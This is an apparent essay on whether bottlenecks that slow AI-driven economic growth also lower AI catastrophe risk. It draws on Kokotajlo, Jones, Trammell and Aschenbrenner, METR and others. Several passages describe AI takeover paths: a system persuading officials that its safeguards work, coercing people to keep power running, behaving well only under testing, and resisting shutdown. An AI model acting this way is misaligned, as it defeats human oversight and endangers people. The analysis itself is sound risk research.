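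Everyone in this economy is far better off, and no human bottleneck remains. A new good whose output grew quickly would have the opposite effect and push measured growth up. So a GDP forecast for a fully automated economy depends partly on goods that nobody has invented yet. One slow-growing new good would dominate spending only in unusual circumstances, so this is a weak reason to expect slow growth, but it does mean that slow growth wouldn't prove that little has changed.

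In ordinary times GDP is a good guide to living standards. Jones (2025), in the San Francisco Federal Reserve talk *AI and Economic Growth*, reported that GDP per person has a correlation of 0.95 across countries with a broader measure that also includes leisure, life expectancy and inequality. He also thinks the internet changed the world profoundly between 1990 and 2020, although the change is hard to see on a chart of growth. GDP also does not measure danger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports that Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, said in a speech that a society that doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction has made a much worse bargain than its national accounts indicate.

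### Theorems, software and a 2% economy

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.7% of GDP. They also estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew more than 2,000% a year, because companies installed more and better chips while the price of using AI of a given ability fell by about 94% a year. Little of this growth shows up in GDP because firms mostly buy AI as an input. It counts only when it raises the output of what they sell, which takes time.

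To reach the 2,000% figure, Korinek and McKelvey assumed that better benchmark scores are worth proportionally more to users, which they acknowledge is uncertain. They also had to assume that companies divide their computing equally between serving customers and developing models. Even if the true figure is a tenth as large, AI output has been tripling every year while the economy has grown at its usual rate.

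Mathematics shows the same contrast between AI's abilities and economic growth. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* In November, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s. American output per hour rose by an ordinary 2.1% over the year.

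Statisticians generally value research that nobody sells by what it costs to produce, so a freely available proof that takes a few days of computing adds less to GDP than one that takes a department ten years. This is reasonable, since neither proof made anybody noticeably richer in 2026. But the proofs that AI systems produce are strong evidence of how well those systems reason.

Jones notes in his May 2026 slides that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Software is commercially valuable, but it is such a small part of GDP that growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would stay modest however far AI systems surpassed human programmers.

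*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two measures of the speed of an AI "takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year. On Bostrom's measure, a takeoff could be fast while GDP hardly moved, if the progress stayed inside laboratories. Some researchers find that case especially worrying because outsiders would see little until a company released its systems.

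### Could AI take over before growth accelerates?

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, makes the best-known case that AI could become dangerous while the economy grows slowly. Kokotajlo argues that people worried about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities, and each would follow its abilities after a different delay. He therefore thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together bears the burden of proof.

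He gives several reasons why growth might come second. Raising the growth rate of the whole world means designing and testing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years. It also requires AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. But gaining political power may need only one very capable system. If that system cost a million dollars a day to run, it would be too expensive for ordinary office work, but a government could easily afford it, since a year would cost about 0.001% of American GDP.

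A system with bad aims might at first need only to persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid, which some respected people would already be saying. Kokotajlo also lists dangers that don't involve an AI with its own aims. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, or AI might make it easier for someone to cause a catastrophe. He says dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could make the world economy grow much faster.

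Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up noticeably until around 1850. Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, less time than many new products need to take over a market. The example shows that power can shift enormously without a rise in global growth, though not that this is usual, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

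He presents the argument as a possibility, and accepts that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. In a later review he stood by the post, and added that he thought most of the risk from AI came from scenarios in which growth accelerates only after that point. He also reported that Christiano still disagreed. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely, and speed up the economy, before a substantially better one existed.

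Christiano's reply depends on fast deployment, which Cowen and others doubt. If hospitals, regulators and universities take decades to adopt AI, laboratories will build many generations of better systems before the first one has much effect on GDP. So bottlenecks in adoption make it more likely that dangerous abilities will arrive before fast growth. Kokotajlo mentions a version of this argument, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which red tape keeps AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around it.

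### Would bottlenecks slow a takeover too?

The best reply to Kokotajlo is that a takeover also needs physical things. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk in public debates, reports that one of the sceptics' arguments is that physical and infrastructural limits prevent a fast AI takeover.

The reply is that AI systems depend on people to mine copper, make chips, repair power lines and replace failed parts in data centres. A system that killed or lost all these people would stop working, probably within weeks. To survive without them, it would need robots to do all this work, including making more robots, which amounts to fully automating heavy industry. Building all this would take years, be slowed by the same shortages of power and chips that slow growth, and be easy to see in economic statistics.

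AI's dependence on human labour is a strong argument against sudden extinction caused by an AI system that wants to go on existing. It is a weaker argument against a takeover that leaves people alive and working. Rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour, and an AI system could pay, persuade or threaten people to keep the power stations running. An army also needs far fewer machines than an economy does. The United States spends about 3% of GDP on defence, so a military could automate much of what it does while hospitals and building sites carried on as before.

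Suppose an AI system gains enough influence in 2030 that nobody can switch it off or correct it, and robots become good enough to replace human workers in 2045. Bottlenecks would have delayed the worst consequences by 15 years, but the last chance to prevent them would still have passed in 2030. Someone who used AI to make a weapon wouldn't need the AI system to keep running afterwards.

### How weak links can speed up harm

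Charles Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI, because large gains require strengthening nearly every link in the chain, while great damage may require breaking only one. He gives the example of a bad actor using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The model from earlier sections can show how lopsided this is. Suppose one task accounts for a share s of all costs, the amount of it changes to x times its present level, and every other task stays the same. Total output, compared with its starting level, is then

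(1 − s + s·x^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If a task such as software accounts for 2% of costs and σ is 0.3, improving it without limit (letting x go to infinity) raises total output by about 0.9%. Losing 90% of the task instead sets x to 0.1 and cuts total output by about half, since (0.02 × 0.1^−2.33 + 0.98)^−0.43 ≈ 0.49. By comparison, American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

| Change in a task with 2% of costs | Output at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
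|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited improvement | +0.9% | +2.0% | +6.2% |
| Doubles | +0.7% | +1.0% | +1.2% |
| Falls by half | −3.3% | −2.0% | −1.5% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% | −15% | −6.6% |
| Falls by 99% | −95% | −66% | −19% |

The damage depends on σ as much as the gains do. At σ = 0.75, losing 90% of the task reduces output by about as much as unlimited improvement would raise it. So anyone who uses a σ of 0.3 to predict modest growth is also assuming that the economy is very fragile when something essential fails. A higher σ would make the economy sturdier but also make fast growth from AI more likely.

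These losses are for the first moments after a failure, because the formula leaves out adaptation. People find substitutes and repair what broke. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas before 2022 and stopped pipeline deliveries in September 2022. Germany bought gas elsewhere, firms and households used less, and the economy stagnated but didn't collapse. Some industrial leaders had predicted a collapse, while economists including Ben Moll, who has bet against explosive growth, had predicted a manageable loss.

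Repair also limits the total cost. If a cyberattack cut a country's output in half for one week, it would lose about 1% of a year's output, which would be painful but much less than the table suggests. A longer failure would cost more, and several at once could leave nobody with spare capacity to help. The formula describes economic damage, so it is a poor guide to extinction or other harm that nobody can repair. In his slides, Jones imagines a virus more lethal than Ebola whose symptoms don't appear for three months. Substitution and rebuilding would help the survivors of such an epidemic, but the deaths would be permanent.

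Speed is the other part of Jones's argument. According to a commentary on interest.co.nz, a hacker needs only one flaw and can launch an AI-enabled attack instantly, while institutions respond slowly. The hospitals, banks and local governments that take years to adopt AI may also take years to replace old software that AI can break into. The slow adoption behind Cowen's low growth estimate would then be a source of danger.

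A summary of Jones and Tonetti's February seminar at Princeton (2026) gives a more hopeful reading of the same model. It puts the delay before explosive growth at 75 years and suggests that humanity may have time to solve its problems, including the existential risks of AI. But the 75 years are how long the economy takes to automate nearly all of its weak links, and Jones's hacker could act long before then.

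### What the surge in software flaws shows

But an attack is also a chain of tasks, so attackers face bottlenecks too. The steps include finding a flaw in a program, turning it into a working attack, choosing a victim and getting away with the proceeds. The record of software security in 2026 is a rough test of how much it matters when AI makes only some of these steps much easier.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that in July VulnCheck put the share exploited at about 1% for flaws found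 by AI, and that one of its researchers said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

Because the total doubled, a steady share still means twice as many exploited flaws, about 1,400 by mid-November compared with about 700 in 2025. Other counts rose more slowly. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that the American government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The firms use different definitions, but they agree that attacks have increased and that discoveries of flaws have increased more.

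This supports a moderate version of the bottleneck reply. AI made one step of an attack far easier, but the remaining steps kept the harm from growing as fast. Those steps may not stay slow, because Google's researchers found that criminals were getting better at using AI to turn published flaws into attacks. Cisco's security researchers, whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would help defenders.

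Defenders face a bottleneck too, since someone has to fix each flaw and install the repair. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to decide what to fix first based on which flaws attackers are using, which systems are exposed and how much the business depends on them. Reports of flaws doubled within a year while GDP grew at an ordinary rate, so an economist looking for AI's effects in the growth figures would have missed a change that affects almost every organisation that uses a computer.

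### Why METR thinks the present risk is low

If slow growth doesn't make AI safe, today's limited safety must have another cause. Anthropic regularly reports on the risk that its own models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also kept its estimate of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had begun to score near the maximum on its best tests.

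In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

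On METR's account, the main protection in mid-2026 was one that AI companies are working to remove. Economic bottlenecks could preserve it only by slowing progress in AI itself, and METR's figures for Anthropic's models suggest that this progress has sped up. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version of its report.

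## Does a slower transition lower the total risk?

If bottlenecks slow AI research as well as the economy, very powerful AI could take decades to arrive instead of years. The delay would give people more time to prepare, but it would also lengthen the period in which something could go wrong. Total risk falls only if their preparations reduce the danger by more than the extra years add to it.

### What extra time could buy

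Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that slowness protects people in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because organisations and laws change slowly, and they think caution about unreliable systems is one reason for the delay. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Outside researchers found the problem while hospitals could still switch the tool off.

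Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that an AI system might cause a disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. They expect firms to test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, and a system that misread instructions would fail those tests. They would control AI with audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access, so that safety doesn't depend on the system having good aims.

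This argument is convincing for failures that are frequent, do limited damage and are easy to see. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well while people are testing it, or for a pathogen that someone releases once. Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed their claim. In a November 2025 essay with Kokotajlo and other forecasters, they agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon.

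More time also helps regulators only if they use it. Dario Amodei worries that early policy actions are at least a year out of step with AI's progress. Legislatures and regulators are among the slow institutions in Cowen's argument. They may be slow both to adopt AI and to regulate it, and they catch up only if AI slows down more than they do.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives a different reason for calm in his post "I think we will be ok". He describes the usual fear as a superintelligent AI killing people because it believes they threaten its existence. But he expects people not to threaten it, because it will be too valuable to them, which is also why they are not slowing AI down now. He worries more about malicious people using AI before superintelligence arrives.

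Gans's argument gets weaker if growth is slow, and he doesn't claim that slow growth brings safety. If AI raised growth from 2% to 2.5% for ten years and its gains disappeared when people switched it off, they would lose about 5% of their income. If it had raised growth to 10%, they would lose more than half. Slow growth would therefore make AI easier to give up, which helps people keep control but gives the superintelligence in Gans's argument more reason to fear being switched off. Even without that fear, a superintelligence could have a motive for conflict. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an AI system with almost any open-ended goal would seek resources, which could bring it into conflict with people who had never threatened it.

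In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Charles Jones suggests that the world in which AI raises growth a lot may also be the one in which its existential risks are real. "Maybe those two things go together," he says. If he is right, slow growth would be evidence of lower risk, but how strong that evidence is depends on why growth is slow.

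Suppose, for illustration, that three futures are equally likely. In the first, AI stays weak, growth is slow, and the risk of catastrophe is 1%. In the second, AI becomes powerful and growth is fast. In the third, AI becomes powerful but bottlenecks keep growth slow. The risk is 15% in both futures with powerful AI, so the overall risk is about 10%. Someone who learned only that growth would be slow should lower the estimate to 8%, but someone who learned that bottlenecks would keep growth slow despite powerful AI should raise it to 15%. Economists who expect bottlenecks but are optimistic about the technology, as Cowen is, are predicting the third future.

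### Yearly risk and the number of years

Total risk depends on the risk per year and the number of years. In the invented figures below, a fast transition is four times as dangerous per year as a slow one, but the slow one lasts eight times as long. The table assumes that the danger ends when the transition does.

| Transition | Risk of catastrophe per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 9.6% |
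| 40 years | 0.5% throughout | 18% |
| 40 years | 0.5% at first, falling by 4% each year | 9.6% |
| 40 years | 0.5% at first, falling by 10% each year | 4.8% |

If the risk stays at 0.5% a year, the slow transition is nearly twice as dangerous as the fast one. The two are equally dangerous if safety work makes each year 4% less risky than the year before, and the slow one is much safer if each year is 10% less risky. The case for a slow transition therefore depends on how fast safety work reduces the yearly risk, which nobody has measured.

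The slow path still has an advantage for people alive now. After five years its total risk is 2.5%, compared with 9.6% on the fast path. The slow path's total risk takes 20 years to reach the fast path's. A 70-year-old could reasonably prefer a different speed from someone who cares mainly about distant generations.

The same arithmetic applies to rules that limit risk per month. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. A company that stayed just under the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, and three such companies would together run about 30%. A monthly cap therefore keeps total risk low only if the dangerous period is short or the risk falls well below the cap.

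### The risk of being somewhere and the risk of getting there

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain when faster progress raises or lowers risk. They distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. A world with nuclear weapons runs a state risk every year, even if nobody invents anything new. A laboratory that creates a new virus runs a transition risk, and so does a company that builds an AI system whose effects nobody knows in advance.

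The main measure is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year if none has happened so far. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative risk, and the higher that is, the lower the chance of survival. If all the risk is state risk, the risk from crossing any range of technology is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, so crossing it twice as fast halves the risk. In one example, a sudden ten-year leap forward, from a year with a hazard rate of 0.1%, raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

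Stopping is the worst policy under state risk, because catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

With transition risk, the hazard itself depends on the speed of progress. If the hazard is proportional to speed^ζ, the risk from crossing a range of technology is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Pure state risk is the case in which ζ is 0. The table shows the effect of halving the speed of progress while safety policy stays the same.

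| How the hazard responds to speed | ζ | Cumulative risk at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pure state risk) | 0 | Doubles |
| Less than proportionally | 0.5 | Rises by 41% |
| Proportionally | 1 | Stays the same |
| More than proportionally | 2 | Halves |

If each new AI system is like a separate round of Russian roulette, ζ is 1 and slowing down doesn't lower the total risk. Slowing down helps if two new systems are more dangerous when they arrive together than one after the other. That is plausible for AI, since engineers who have seen the first system go wrong can fix the second. But the benefit depends on the lessons applying to later systems, which may be much more capable, and on people using the extra time for safety work.

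Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) quantifies these conditions for an AI laboratory. The scenario covers the 18 months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the risk of losing control at full speed is 75%. That is far above the medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers, so the differences in risk between cases are more informative than the absolute levels.

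If the laboratory pauses capability research for a year at the start and moves the freed computing power to safety research, the risk falls to 15%. If half of what it learns no longer applies by the end, the risk falls only to about 31%. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that limit the laboratory's research computing and so slow development by a year raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models.

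A slowdown caused by bottlenecks is less helpful than a planned pause. A shortage of chips leaves less computing power for safety research as well as for building stronger models, and slow adoption by hospitals and universities doesn't slow AI laboratories unless it cuts their revenue. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, a plan proposed by the think tank IFP would encourage companies to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving users and developing applications. Capabilities would then advance more slowly while their use spread faster, which is almost the reverse of what happens when adoption is slow.

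### Would richer societies buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth can make people safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard could then rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, as some kinds of pollution have done. On this view, bottlenecks that hold back income also delay adequate spending on safety.

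The abstract of their later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), describes the growth rate that minimises risk as typically positive and possibly high. If that rate were above Cowen's 2.5%, slow growth would make the world both poorer and more dangerous. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all."

That goes further than the paper does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three caveats: their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and they assume that governments make the best trade-off between consumption and safety. They also show that the result can reverse if safety policy doesn't respond to technology. In their example, the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls each year regardless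 of technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows faster than linearly, the chance is zero.

Rivalry is another reason to doubt that rich societies will choose safety. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how high consumption gets. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer between 1950 and 1980 while building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

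Cost disease predicts uneven progress, which undermines another assumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, that dangerous and protective technologies accelerate together. AI might quickly improve software, including software for attacking computers or designing pathogens, while vaccine trials and public administration improve slowly. Dangerous technology could then arrive sooner without protective technology arriving much sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers directing effort away from speeding up science and towards other goals, and suggests that doing so for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

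### When people are the bottleneck

Some of the slow steps in an organisation are people checking what machines do. Suppose a clerk takes nine hours to prepare a loan file and a manager takes one hour to check it. Removing the check would save a tenth of the time. If AI prepares the file in six minutes, the check takes 60 of the 66 minutes, and removing it lets the bank handle files eleven times as fast. The manager works as before, but the bank now gives up far more output by keeping the check, which is cost disease applied to oversight.

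Firms have reasons to keep some checks, since a bad loan costs money, and the law reserves some decisions for people. But Growiec and Prettner think competition will weaken these limits. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose out to rivals that don't, and they suggest the pressure may be strongest in the armed forces. They argue that slow human decisions would not hold back a great deal of possible growth for long, because somebody would eventually take the opportunity to remove the bottleneck. Removing it would also reduce people's control.

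*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to listen to them. For example, a state that earns its revenue from AI companies depends less on the consent of its citizens, as some oil states do now. People could lose control this way without any AI system rebelling, because each replacement may be sensible for the organisation that makes it.

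Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related path in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Both accounts are compatible with growth of 2.5% a year. Slow change gives people more time to object, but there may be no single moment when objecting seems urgent.

Permanent weak links, the essential tasks that AI never takes over, offer a partial defence against loss of human control. In Jones and Tonetti's version of that future, nearly all income goes to workers, who would keep a good deal of bargaining power. Electricians and nurses could bring a country to a halt by going on strike. But people could remain essential to the economy and still lose control of the most important decisions, such as those about credit, policing or war.

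People can also keep power without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because pensioners have working relatives and governments that still need workers, and we have no example of a democracy where almost no one's work is needed.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, and observes that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Bottlenecks call that assumption into question. If a shortage of chips stalls AI, people stop losing influence to it for a while. If the bottleneck is human judgement, progress continues as firms and governments remove the bottleneck by relying less on people's decisions, which gradually reduces human control.

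### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if a slower transition is no safer, a forecast of slower growth reduces how much risk is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when people should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his simple model, the answer depends on the value of a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption per person. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile only if it adds at least six percentage points of growth for each percentage point of yearly extinction risk.

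With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, running the AI is worthwhile at first. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so at some point they should stop. How soon depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At a risk aversion of one (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of two, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% chance, and at three they should accept a 2% chance. If the risk were 2% a year, they should never start.

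If AI adds only half a percentage point to annual growth, as Cowen estimates, it passes the six-to-one test only if the annual risk of extinction is below about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

Jones also has a fuller model in which people adopt AI once and face a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, incomes grow 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking at each growth rate with AI. The rows for 10% and infinite growth are Jones's own results, and the others come from putting different growth rates into his formula.

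| Growth with AI | Risk aversion 1.01 (almost log utility) | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion of two, someone who expects 2.5% growth should accept about a sixth of the risk that someone who expects 10% growth should. Expecting slower growth is therefore a reason for more caution, unless one also expects AI to be correspondingly safer. Someone who thinks AI will stay weak can consistently expect both slower growth and less danger. But someone who thinks AI will be very capable, and that hospitals and regulators will waste most of its abilities, expects smaller benefits and has no obvious reason to expect less danger.

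Waiting also means giving up less income when growth is slow. On Cowen's estimate, incomes after five years would be about 2.5% higher with AI than without it. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, they would be 46% higher. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, although his model does not include that option.

Low growth weakens the case for haste only if AI also does little for health. Jones finds that, at 10% growth and a risk aversion of two, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. By the same formula, the acceptable risk would still be about 26% at 2.5% growth, because nearly all the benefit comes from longer lives. Slow clinical trials give some reason to expect small health gains, but modest GDP growth doesn't rule out large ones.

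The value Jones puts on life is open to challenge too. Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on protection from asteroids, while Jones's calculation uses $10 million. A lower value would justify taking much more risk. But governments may spend too little on rare disasters, in which case their budgets are a poor guide to what people want. Jones's method may also be too tolerant of risk, because it treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would think the chance of extinction worse, since extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

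Growiec and Prettner expect AI that can do all economically valuable work to raise growth towards 20–30% a year, assuming that energy and other physical inputs don't limit growth. Even with gains that large, they find that a planner acting for humanity, with a realistic level of risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and might refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. If well-being has no upper limit, as with log utility, the planner can choose to go ahead despite some risk, but would still pay heavily for safety. If bottlenecks kept growth far below 20%, the planner would gain less from going ahead and so have more reason to refuse.
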